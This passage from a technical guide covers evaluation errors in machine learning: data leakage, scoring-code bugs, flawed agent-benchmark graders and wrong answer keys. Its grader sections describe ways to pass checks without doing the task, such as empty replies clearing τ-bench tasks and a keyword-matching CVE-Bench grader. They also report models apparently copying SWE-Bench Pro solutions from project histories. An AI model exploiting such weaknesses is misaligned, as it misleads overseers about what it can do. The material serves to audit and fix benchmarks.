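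*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) tested five errors on only eight data sets, two of them artificial. With three kinds of model and five random splits for each data set, that made 600 paired comparisons. Runs on the same data set resemble each other, so Sharma averaged each error's runs within a data set, which left eight results per error.

The table gives the average increase in AUC in points. One point is 0.01, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.84 is four points.

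| Error | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling with all the data | 0.1 or less | −0.01 |
| Filling in missing values with all the data | Under 0.5 | −0.11 |
| Selecting inputs with all the data | 0.1 with few inputs, 1.8 with many | 1.93 |
| Target encoding with all the data | 2.1 | 2.42 |
| Copies of test cases in the training set | 0.4 to 2.4, depending on the model | 1.52 |
| Oversampling before the split | 7 to 25, depending on the number of rows | |
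| Picking the best of 10 configurations on test data | 4.0 | |
| Picking the best of 10 seeds on test data | 4.5 or 1.6 | |
| Stopping training by the test score | 1.3 | |
| Ignoring time order | 2.3 | |

In both studies, scaling and simple imputation made almost no difference on average. Their figures for target encoding are also close, even though Roth used the categories already in the data and Sharma added random ones.

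Roth calls picking models and seeds on the test set the dominant problem, although oversampling before the split added more to the score. Roth ranks errors mainly by the average increase divided by its standard deviation across data sets, so errors with consistent effects rank higher. Picking the best of ten configurations raised the score in 92% of the data sets and gets 0.93 on this measure. Oversampling gets only 0.55 because its effect varied so much. The size of the increase is the better guide to what to check first.

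### Category size and model type

Target encoding leaks more when categories are small. Sharma measured this by giving logistic regression a random category of varying size. The AUC rose by 5.87 points with two cases per category, 2.87 with five, 1.24 with ten, 0.84 with twenty and 0.61 with fifty.

Having many rows in total does not protect against this error. In the main experiment, with about five cases per category, the largest increase (9.79 points) came from the largest data set, 6,366 records on extramarital affairs, which accounts for half of the average increase of 2.42 points. The median increase across the eight data sets was only 0.7 points, compared with 0.8 for selecting inputs and 0.5 for duplicates, so the order of these three errors is not settled.

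The averages are also low because most of the tasks were easy. Five of the eight data sets had a correct AUC above 0.95, which leaves little room for duplicates or a leaky encoding to raise it. On the other three, target encoding added 5.7 points on average and duplicates added 3.7.

The type of model matters as well. These are Sharma's averages in points for each type:

| Error | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Random forest |
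|---|---|---|---|
| Copying 20% of test cases into training | 0.65 | 1.35 | 2.55 |
| Selecting inputs with all the data | 2.51 | 2.53 | 0.74 |
| Target encoding with all the data | 2.56 | 2.60 | 2.09 |

A random forest can isolate a single training case, so it recognises copies of that case well. It can also ignore many useless inputs, which probably explains why it gained less from the leaky selection. Roth found the same pattern with duplicates, where copying 10% of cases added 2.4 points for a single decision tree but 0.4 for naive Bayes, a simple model that treats the inputs as independent. Neither study tested neural networks, which can memorise even more.

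### How much of the selection effect is inflation

Roth's figure of 4.0 points for picking the best configuration overstates the inflation, because it comes from a comparison with a correct run that picks a configuration at random. Suppose ten configurations have an average true AUC of 0.80, and the best has a true AUC of 0.83. A developer who picks that one on the test set might report 0.84. That is four points above what a random pick would average, but only one point is inflation. The other three are real improvement that the developer could also have achieved by choosing on validation data.

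In the full analysis, Roth uses the seed experiment to try to separate luck from real differences between configurations. Changing the seed shouldn't make a method better or worse on average, so the gain from picking the best seed measures luck. Subtracting a matching amount from the gain for configurations leaves the part due to real differences.

| Rows | Gain from picking on test data, in points | Share due to luck | Share due to real differences |
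|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.3 | 88% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 3.6 | 16% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 10% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 3.5 | 8% | 92% |

By this estimate, inflation falls from about 4.7 points at 2,000 rows to 0.3 at 100,000. Roth's summary is that the effect of selecting on test data "does not shrink with more data". The total gain does level off, but with large data sets most of it comes from choosing a better model.

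The gain from picking seeds falls as the number of rows grows, as theory predicts, but the drop between 2,000 and 5,000 rows is much larger than expected. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so the gain should have fallen by about 37% over that range, but it fell by 88%, from 5.9 points to 0.7. Between 500 and 2,000 rows it should have halved but hardly changed. The results for 2,000 and 5,000 rows also come from different collections, with 239 and 151 data sets. It would be unwise to treat 5,000 rows as a threshold above which test-set selection is safe.

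The two estimates for seeds also differ. One experiment found that reporting the best of 10 seeds instead of the average added 4.5 points. Another found that it added 1.6 points for random forests with 10 seeds and 2.6 with 100. It found no gain for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed. The best of ten scores is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, so these results imply a standard deviation across seeds of about 3 points in the first experiment and about 1 for random forests in the second. The larger spread could come from a less stable model, or from letting the seed change the data split as well as the training. Roth's summary gives 8 points for 100 seeds, which fits the first experiment's spread but is three times what the second measured. For random forests with 10 seeds, 1.6 points is the better estimate.

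Two of Roth's experiments also include a run with only one option, where there is nothing to select and the difference should be zero. In one, with a single configuration, the score on test data was 2.1 points lower than in the correct run. Roth attributes this to the test score being noisier, but noise alone doesn't lower an average. In the other, which selected between types of algorithm, the increase was 1.3 points whether there were one, five or eleven types. The runs being compared must therefore have differed in something besides selection, and these two results could be off by a point or two.

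Both studies are preprints by a single author. Roth also develops software designed to block the kinds of error that the study ranks highest.

### When label-free preparation matters

The near-zero results for scaling and imputation are averages for particular data sets, most of which had many more rows than inputs. The bias that Moscovich and Rosset found in such steps depends heavily on the numbers of inputs and cases. In their simplest example, a developer keeps the one input with the largest spread across all the cases, including the test case, and fits a linear regression to n training cases. The bias disappears as n grows if the number of inputs, p, stays fixed. But if p grows while n stays fixed, the measured squared error exceeds the true error by an amount that approaches p/n, which grows without limit.

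The bias grows with p, but so does the variance of the outcome in this set-up. Relative to that variance, the bias settles at about 1/n, or 5% with 20 training cases. It makes the model look worse than it is, which can still lead to a bad decision. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 20 to 25 training cases, the model looked worse than always predicting zero when judged by its validation error, but it was better on new cases. A developer who trusted the validation error would have discarded the better option.

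Another of their examples, which biases the score upwards, is merging rare categories into one group before splitting the data, as many developers do. Suppose there are 20 equally common categories, 20 training cases and one test case, and the developer merges every category that appears fewer than twice in the whole data set. The test case counts as one appearance, so its category is merged only if no training case shares it, which has a probability of 0.95^20, or 36%. A new case has not been counted, so its category is merged if it appears fewer than twice among the 21 cases, which has a probability of 72%.

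If the outcome depends only on the category, and the model predicts the overall average for the merged group, the measured error is half the true error. With 200 training cases, the bias almost disappears. Moscovich and Rosset also found that noise in the outcome or a larger test set can reverse the direction of the bias.

These results are compatible with the two comparisons. Roth found that scaling inflated scores by less than half a point even with 50 rows, but scaling is a mild step. The largest effect Sharma found from a step that doesn't use the labels was a fall of 0.65 points, from imputation on an artificial data set with 150 inputs and 800 rows. Steps that change the data more may have larger effects. Moscovich and Rosset cite a study of gene data by Hornung and colleagues, in which compressing the inputs with principal component analysis before cross-validation made the results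 too optimistic.

### Brain imaging

Rosenblatt and colleagues made a similar comparison with brain scans. Each scan provided almost 36,000 inputs, which were connections between 268 brain regions, but their main data set had only about 400 to 600 participants. They predicted three outcomes, including the attention problems described earlier.

| Outcome | Correlation when evaluated correctly | Added by selecting connections on all the data | Added by repeating 20% of participants |
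|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Score on a reasoning test | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The errors added most to scores when the scans carried the least information about what was being predicted, because a model with little real signal to find learns mostly from the leak. The same error can therefore account for the entire result in one project and be harmless in another, where the signal is strong enough for the model to find without the leak. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a since-retracted 2017 paper on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people, whose model had no predictive power once other researchers removed the leak from its input selection.

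Selection inflated the score least in the largest of their four data sets, which had nearly 8,000 children. Two other errors had almost no effect on average. Using all the data to correct for differences between scanning sites changed the correlation by at most 0.01, and splitting families between training and test added at most 0.02, or up to 0.04 when everyone was a twin. But if one site had scanned the patients and another the healthy participants, the site correction could have had a large effect, as it may have in the cancer microbiome study.

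An error with a small average effect can still change the score substantially in a small study. In samples of 100 children, splitting families between training and test data changed the correlation between predicted and actual reasoning scores by −0.34 to +0.25 in a single cross-validation. With 400 children, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. Repeating the cross-validation with different splits and taking the median narrowed these ranges.

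### What to check first

None of these comparisons covered inputs that reveal the outcome, though such an input can raise a score to perfect. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes a possible example from autism research. In a blind challenge using brain scans, the best entries reached an AUC of about 0.80, and 0.72 at a site added later. Studies that add questionnaire data report accuracy of 95% to 100%. Clinicians diagnose autism by observing behaviour, so a questionnaire about behaviour may contain much of the diagnosis.

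The comparisons also measure how much an error adds when it occurs, not how often it occurs. Selecting inputs using all the data has a large effect, but Rosenblatt and colleagues think it is probably rare in published brain imaging work. By contrast, almost every project compares several models, so there are many opportunities to choose one using the test set.

The table suggests an order for checking an evaluation. A reviewer can skip the rows that do not apply.

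| If the data have | Check first | Evidence on how much the error adds |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs from working records, such as hospital or loan files | Whether any input records or follows from the outcome | Individual cases only |
| Several records per person, slide or machine | Whether the split keeps them together | Individual studies, with drops from about 1 point to 20, and the repeated participants in brain imaging |
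| Dates, for a model that will predict the future | Whether the test cases come after the training cases | 14 data sets, of which just over half showed any inflation |
| Images or text from merged collections | Copies, then shortcuts | Individual cases; the tabular comparisons cover only exact copies |
| A rare outcome | Whether oversampling came after the split | Strong: Roth's comparison and the 11 rebuilt studies of premature birth |
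| Nearly as many inputs as cases, or more | Whether input selection was repeated in each fold | Strong: both tabular comparisons, brain imaging and gene data |
| Categories with fewer than about 20 cases | Whether target encoding used test outcomes | Good: both tabular comparisons |
| A few thousand rows or fewer | How many models and seeds the developer tried on the test set | Strong that it inflates scores, weaker on how much |

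The order of the first four rows is a judgement. These errors come first because they can invalidate the whole score, and because cross-validation that is correct in every other respect would not reveal them. The effect of ignoring time order varies especially widely around its average. On credit card fraud, it added 12 points in a sample of 20,000 transactions but 1.3 points in the full set of 284,000.

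For an ordinary table with many more rows than inputs, scaling and simple imputation can rank last. Data preparation should rank higher when there are only a few dozen cases, or when it corrects for a site, machine or laboratory that handled mostly one class.

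## Checking the scoring code, answer keys and graders

A developer who splits the data correctly, prepares it fold by fold and chooses the model on validation data can still report the wrong score because of a fault in the scoring code, the answer key or the grader, which is the test, program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. These faults take little work to fix once someone finds them. The model doesn't change, so a developer who has saved its answers only needs to score them again.

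### Bugs in scoring code

Scoring a conventional model takes a few lines of code that match each prediction to its case, compare it with the true outcome and average the results.

If the scoring code matches predictions to the wrong rows, the score usually drops towards chance and someone investigates. With forecasts, the same mistake can raise the score. Suppose a model predicts that each day's electricity demand will equal the previous day's. If the code is off by one row, it compares the forecast for Tuesday with Monday's actual demand. The two numbers are equal, so the model appears perfect.

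A faulty match can also change how much each case counts. If a patient has five visits and the code matches predictions to outcomes by patient number instead of visit number, it produces 25 pairs instead of five. That patient then counts 25 times as much as someone with one visit.

Scoring code can leave failed cases out of the calculation. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, the program crashes on 100, and the model gets 720 of the other 900 right. Accuracy is 80% if the code divides by 900 and 72% if it divides by 1,000. The cases that crash a program are often unusual, such as very long documents or damaged scans, so the 80% may describe only the easier part of the test.

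Programs usually process test cases in batches, and some average the batch scores without weighting them by batch size. With 130 cases and a batch size of 64, the last batch has only two cases. If the model gets 48, 48 and 2 right, the batch accuracies are 75%, 75% and 100%, which average 83%. The true accuracy is 98 out of 130, or 75%. Averaging AUC is unsafe even when the batches are equal in size, because AUC is calculated by comparing pairs of cases, and the average leaves out every pair split between batches.

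Some neural networks also let the cases in a batch affect one another. In batch normalisation, the network rescales its internal values during training using the mean and spread of the current batch. For testing, the developer has to switch the network to averages stored during training. Otherwise, the prediction for one patient depends on which other patients are in the batch, which can raise or lower the test score. For example, if a new hospital's scanner makes brighter images, rescaling a batch of 64 of its scans removes some of the extra brightness and improves the score, but a doctor who submits a single scan would not get that correction.

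### The gzip classifier

In 2023 a scoring rule made a 14-line program appear to beat BERT, a widely used neural network for text. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*, sorted texts by topic with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. If two texts are similar, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them alone. Writing C(x) for the compressed length of text x, and xy for the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

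(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

If two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance between them is (700 − 400) / 500, or 0.6. To classify a new text, the program finds the training texts closest to it and copies their most common label. Jiang and colleagues reported that this method beat BERT on all five data sets that differed from the text BERT had learned from, four of them in languages with few digital resources.

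The classifier predicted each text's label from the two closest texts. When their labels differed, neither was more common, and the scoring code counted the case as correct if either label was right. A program in real use can't know which label to pick. When one of the two is right, picking at random will be correct half the time.

Ken Schutte, who reported the problem, published corrected code, *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*. On AG News, a set of English news items, accuracy was 0.937 under the original rule and 0.863 with ties broken at random. The 7.4-point gap means that exactly one of the two neighbours had the right label for about 15% of the test items.

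Top-2 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if either of two labels is right, is a legitimate measure if every model in the comparison is scored that way, but BERT was scored on only one label. Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification with KNN*, recalculated the gzip scores by averaging two scores, one that counted every tie between a right and a wrong label as correct and one that counted every such tie as wrong. With two neighbours, this average equals the expected score when ties are broken at random.

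Schutte also found that some of the data sets had some of the same texts in training and test. The last column of the table gives the share of distinct test texts that also appeared in the training set.

| Data set | BERT | Gzip, either label counts | Gzip, ties broken at random | Test texts also in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 0.838 | 0.891 | 0.828 | 23.8% |
| Kirundi news | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.807 | 90.4% |
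| Filipino posts about dengue | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.851 | 100% |
| Swahili news | 0.897 | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.5% |

BERT is ahead on all four once gzip has to choose one label. The Swahili result is the cleanest, because the training and test sets shared almost no texts. The Filipino result has no value for either method, because the test set was the same as the training set. Opitz thinks a bug in the data-loading software caused this. Each text's closest neighbour was therefore itself, and the gzip score fell to 0.851 only because the second neighbour often had a different label.

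The paper's main author defended the scoring rule in a reply on the project's GitHub page. The code had an option to break ties at random, but the published results did not use it. Opitz found that gzip kept some of its advantage when training data was scarce. With five examples per class and ties broken at random, it beat BERT in Kinyarwanda and Swahili but lost in the other two languages.

The mistake was easy to make because the same loop made each prediction and scored it, so the true label was available when a tie came up. A safer design uses two programs. The first has no access to the true labels and writes a single prediction per case to a file, and the second reads the file and scores it.

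### Graders that accept wrong work

Language models and agents often produce outputs, such as sentences, code or database changes, that a program can't score just by comparing them with a stored label. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied 17 agent benchmarks, drew up a checklist and applied it to ten of them. They checked whether a pass means that the agent completed the task (outcome validity) and whether completing the task requires the ability being tested (task validity). Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity.

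In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, one question asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer was 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which makes 53, and the language model grading the answers accepted it. The grader also accepted an empty reply on questions whose correct answer was "N/A". *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the checklist, puts the total error in WebArena scores at 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

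τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, includes some deliberately impossible tasks, such as refunding a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these, but the grader checked only that the booking database was unchanged at the end. An agent that gave only empty replies therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another trivial agent, which replied with the entire contents of the database, passed 40%, because on a few tasks the grader only searched the reply for a certain piece of text.

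Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%, but that figure applies to the agent that does nothing. A competent agent that refuses an impossible refund should pass. Real agents' scores are inflated by the share of tasks they pass without understanding the rules, and the scores don't show how large that share is. The do-nothing agent's result is still worth publishing beside the others, because most readers would assume it scores zero.

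Software tests can also be too weak to catch incorrect programs. In KernelBench, models write fast programs for graphics chips, and the benchmark checks their output on random inputs. One task is to subtract 2 from each number and replace any negative result with zero. If the test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the right output is always zero, so a program that ignores its input and returns zeros would pass. The random inputs also varied only in value, not in shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests, checked them by hand and ran them on programs an earlier team had generated. They found that the original tests had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

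CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications, had a similar weakness. In one kind of attack, the agent makes the database pause with a SLEEP command and infers information from the delay. The grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass even if the command never ran. This overstated performance by 32.5%.

Some flaws lowered agents' scores. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its graders check for particular elements on live web pages. When the websites changed, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. That figure is best read as an upper limit, because 13 is 28% of 46 and the agent would have lost that much only if it could otherwise have solved every broken task.

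### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. An agent reads a description of a change, edits the code, and passes if the edited code satisfies tests the agent has not seen. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. In July it published an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation.

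An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and two separate reviews examined the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code and earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers looked at each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

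The audit sorts the flaws into four types, which affect scores in different directions.

| Flaw | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Test too strict | The test requires a function name that the description never mentions | Lowers |
| Description incomplete | The test checks a requirement that nobody could have inferred | Lowers |
| Description misleading | The description asks for one space and the test expects two | Lowers |
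| Test covers too little | The test checks only part of the requested change | Raises |

The example with the spaces is a real case from a project called OpenLibrary, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

In SWE-bench, the benchmark's predecessor, an agent's wrong solution passed because the test covered too little. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in two columns, x and y. The agent's code removed the missing values from each column separately, which works only if they are in the same rows. If x is missing in row 3 and y in row 7, the remaining values no longer line up. In the test data, both columns had missing values in the same rows, so the test didn't catch the error.

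Most of the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro lower scores. The AI-assisted review identified low test coverage as the main problem in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers did so in about 69 (9.4%). In each review, the other 170 to 180 flawed tasks had flaws that mainly reject good work. The two reviews disagreed mostly about low coverage, probably because noticing it requires thinking of a case that the test leaves out.

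If 170 tasks rejected every fair solution, even a perfect programmer would score no more than 77%, yet the best models reached 80.3%. Some of them must have passed tests that required details missing from the task description. They may have guessed those details from the surrounding code or had access to the original solution. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

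The 30% could be too low, because nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. It could also be too high, because the reviewers knew that every task they saw was under suspicion. OpenAI also had a stake in the result, since its coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder.

### What a grader's errors do to a score

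A grader can make two kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, and their effect depends on how good the model is. Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, has estimated both error rates for SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, the company picked 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the right ones. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

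If a model truly solves a share t of the tasks, a grader with the SWE-Bench Pro error rates would report

0.76 × t + 0.085 × (1 − t).

A model that solves 10% of the tasks would score 15%, one that solves 50% would score 42%, and one that solves 90% would score 69%. The two errors cancel when a model solves about 26% of the tasks. The grader inflates scores below that point and lowers them above it. The grader also shrinks differences, so two models that are truly 10 points apart appear to be about 7 points apart.

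Subtracting 0.085 from a reported score and dividing by 0.675 gives an estimate of the true score. The estimate is only as accurate as the error rates, which are rough. Each benchmark supplied 900 attempts but only 30 tasks, and a strict test tends to reject correct solutions to the same task repeatedly. If each task's test accepts either all correct solutions or none, the margin of error on the 24% rate of rejecting correct solutions is about 15 points. At exactly 24%, a perfect model would score 76%, which is again less than the 80.3% that real models reached.

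Datacurve also designed both its own benchmark and the comparison. Its low rejection rate is plausible, though, because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes DeepSWE's graders as hand-written programs that check what the code does instead of how the agent wrote it. Only an audit by someone without a competing product could settle the exact figures.

### Language models as graders

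When a language model grades answers, its mistakes can favour one model over another. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, tested this on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 competition mathematics problems. They corrected faulty problem statements and set aside 247 problems that a grader can't mark against a single stored answer, such as proofs and problems with a missing picture. They then had five leading models answer the other 4,181 and graded every answer twice, once with the benchmark's own grader, Omni-Judge, and once with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

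The two graders, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, ranked the models differently, and Gemini 3 Pro came first only when GPT-5 mini did the grading. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge gave one model a score 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and gave another a score nearly 4 points higher.

The two graders, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. After excluding cases where the problem or its stored answer was faulty, they found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. Most of its errors were failures to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one case, it rejected an answer that differed from the key only in how far a fraction had been simplified. The 96.4% figure doesn't measure how often GPT-5 mini is right overall, because it covers only disagreements and both graders can make the same mistake.

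The benchmark was at fault in 14 of the 100 disagreements. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The answer key listed four pairs, none with a number above 3. But 9 and 2 also work, since 18 − 1 = 17 divides 81 + 4 = 85. GPT-5 gave a complete answer. Omni-Judge accepted it, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the key as correct, and a grader that follows such instructions will repeat any error in the key.

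### Finding wrong answer keys

Benchmarks can have thousands of questions, which is too many to check by hand. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses models' results on the questions to choose which ones an expert should review.

The method relies on good models doing better than weak ones on every sound question. Suppose 40 strong and 40 weak models answer a sound question, and the grader marks 36 of the strong ones and 20 of the weak ones right. On a question with a wrong key, most of the strong models give the true answer and get no credit, so the grader might mark only 4 strong models and 12 weak ones right. The models marked right on this question then tend to do worse on the others, which is a sign that the question is faulty.

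The full procedure is as follows.

1. Build a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, with a 1 for every answer marked right and a 0 for every answer marked wrong.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. Truong and colleagues use the tetrachoric correlation, which suits yes/no data because it estimates how strongly two underlying abilities are related.
3. Average each question's correlations with all the others. If one ability explains all the results, and more ability always means a better chance of success, none of the correlations should be negative.
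4. Rank the questions from the lowest average upwards and have an expert review the first 50.
5. To save the expert time, first give a language model each question, its key and some sample answers, and ask it to name any flaw and explain it.

Truong and colleagues tried this on nine benchmarks. In the best case, experts confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 questions, or 84%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed. For one about the total cost of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

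Grading faults were much more common than wrong answer keys. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions had a flaw. The grading was at fault in 28 of these, one had a wrong key, and one was ambiguous. These counts depend on the software that graded the answers, so another team using the same questions may not have the problem. Grading faults can still decide a ranking when most models get nearly everything right. Truong and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the earlier revision and second afterwards.

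In a benchmark of harmful requests, the screening flagged a prompt, written in heavy slang, about a "bird" who schemes to climb the corporate ladder. "Bird" meant a woman, and the prompt tested whether models would write a negative stereotype. Models that took the word literally and wrote about a bird scored better.

The method needs answers from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training make similar mistakes. The method can't assess a question that every model gets right or every model gets wrong. It may also flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest, so an expert has to make the final decision. The 84% is the share of flagged questions that were faulty, so it doesn't measure how many of the faulty questions the method found.

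According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), most benchmark owners agree that measurements should be more reliable but are reluctant to commit to continual corrections.

FrontierMath had much harder questions and many more wrong answers. Epoch AI built it from original problems by professional mathematicians, and a typical problem takes a researcher several hours or more. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported a worse result than the first estimate.

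| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the first version | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 | 338 |

In total, 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%, were faulty. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version, while the rankings stayed similar. The best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3. If every faulty problem in the first version had rejected the right answer, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 58%.

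Few people can check a problem that takes an expert hours, which helps explain how so many errors survived expert vetting. AI models now make such reviews affordable, but they can also bias the results. If reviewers recheck only the questions where strong models disagree with the key, the corrections can raise those models' scores but not lower them, and the reviewers will miss any mistakes that the key and the models share. A review should therefore also include a random sample of the questions where the models agree with the key.

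### Testing the measurement

The most direct way to test a grader is to give it answers whose correct marks are known. Zhu and colleagues' checklist recommends running a program that solves every task correctly and reporting the score of a trivial agent. The table lists other submissions that would have exposed the faults described above.

| Submit | Correct mark | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
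| The reference solution | Pass | A broken task or test environment |
| The right answer in another form, such as "$7.00" for "$7" | Pass | Grading by format |
| Working code written in a different way | Pass | A test that is too strict |
| A near miss, such as 53 for 63 | Fail | A lenient grader |
| Code that handles only the most obvious case | Fail | A test that covers too little |
| An empty reply | Fail | Credit for doing nothing |
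| A list of all possible answers | Fail | Grading by searching for the right text |

A grader should fail an empty reply even when the right response is to refuse. For example, if a customer asks for a refund that is impossible, an agent that replies with nothing has not told the customer that.

Testing a grader on known answers finds only the faults that someone thought of, so a person should also mark a sample of real answers, both passes and failures, without seeing the grader's marks. Suppose an agent has a reported score of 70%, and a person marks 50 of its passes and 50 of its failures. Four of the passes turn out to be wrong and ten of the failures right. The corrected score is 0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 70.4%. The errors nearly cancel here, but the grader misjudged 14 of the 100 answers, and its score for a model that makes different kinds of mistakes could be several points too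 high or too low. Even if all 50 passes had been correct, the true rate of wrong passes could still be as high as about 6%.

The scoring code needs a few checks of its own:

1. Reconcile the counts. The number of cases in the test set should equal the number marked right, marked wrong and failed, and each case's identifier should appear exactly once.
2. Save the individual predictions and recalculate the score from them with separately written code. For a small sample, do it by hand.
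3. Run the model again with the test cases in a different order and a different batch size. Apart from tiny rounding differences, each case should get the same prediction.
4. If an AI agent built the model, don't use the agent's own scoring code. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published scientific models, a separate agent calculates every score on the held-out data with the benchmark's standard program. Another agent looks for attempts to game the evaluation, and the researchers compared its judgements with those of people.
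5. After fixing a fault, score every model in the comparison again, including the older ones, and publish both sets of scores.

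## Comparing with fair baselines, suitable metrics and sound error bars

A correctly computed score can still support a false claim of progress. The metric may reward the wrong behaviour, the baseline may be weaker than it should be, or the difference may be no larger than you would expect by chance.

### Accuracy when positives are rare

When a disease is rare, accuracy can rank a useless model above a useful one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease. A program that answers "no" for everyone is correct for 9,900 patients, or 99%, but finds none of the sick ones. A model that finds 80 of the 100 sick patients and raises 300 false alarms is correct for 9,680, or 96.8%.

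Two other metrics, recall and precision, distinguish the model from the program that always answers "no". Recall is the share of real cases found, which is 80% for the model and zero for the program. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, which for the model is 80 out of 380, or 21%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.33 for the model.

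AUC also exposes that program, but it can make a model look more useful than it is in practice. The 300 false alarms affect only 3% of the healthy patients, so they barely change the AUC, yet they make up four out of five alarms. Precision also depends on how common the disease is. If the developers had tested the same model on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, its precision would have been 96%.

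In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 data sets, using accuracy, AUC, precision, recall, F1 and a correlation measure. On 31% of the data sets, the choice of metric changed which model won. Some disagreement is expected, because a model that flags more cases tends to gain recall and lose precision. Some of the models probably also performed almost equally well, since changing only the random seed reversed the winner about 10% of the time in a separate check. Even so, the choice of metric allows the selective reporting described earlier.

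### Point adjustment

Anomaly detectors monitor readings from machines, servers or spacecraft and flag moments that look like faults. For years, researchers scored them with a rule called point adjustment, which counts every moment of a fault as detected if the detector flags any one of them. They reasoned that a single alert is enough for an engineer to act.

In this example, a machine is faulty from minute 8 to minute 15, and a detector flags minutes 3 and 11. Each character stands for one minute, with an X for a faulty or flagged minute.

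```
Fault      .......XXXXXXXX.....
Flagged    ..X.......X.........
Adjusted   ..X....XXXXXXXX.....
```

Before adjustment, one of the detector's two flags is correct, and it covers one of the eight faulty minutes. Precision is 0.50, recall is 0.125 and F1 is 0.20. Adjustment counts that lucky flag as eight correct ones but still counts the false alarm once. Eight of the nine flagged minutes are then correct and no faulty minute is missed, so F1 rises to 0.94.

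Random flags are almost certain to hit a long fault. A detector that flags 1% of steps at random has a 99% chance of flagging at least one step in a fault that lasts 500 steps. If such faults take up 5% of the record, the detector's adjusted F1 is about 0.91.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, compared random scores with seven published methods on five standard data sets. They gave every method the threshold that produced its best F1. They also tried an untrained detector that treats large sensor readings as suspicious.

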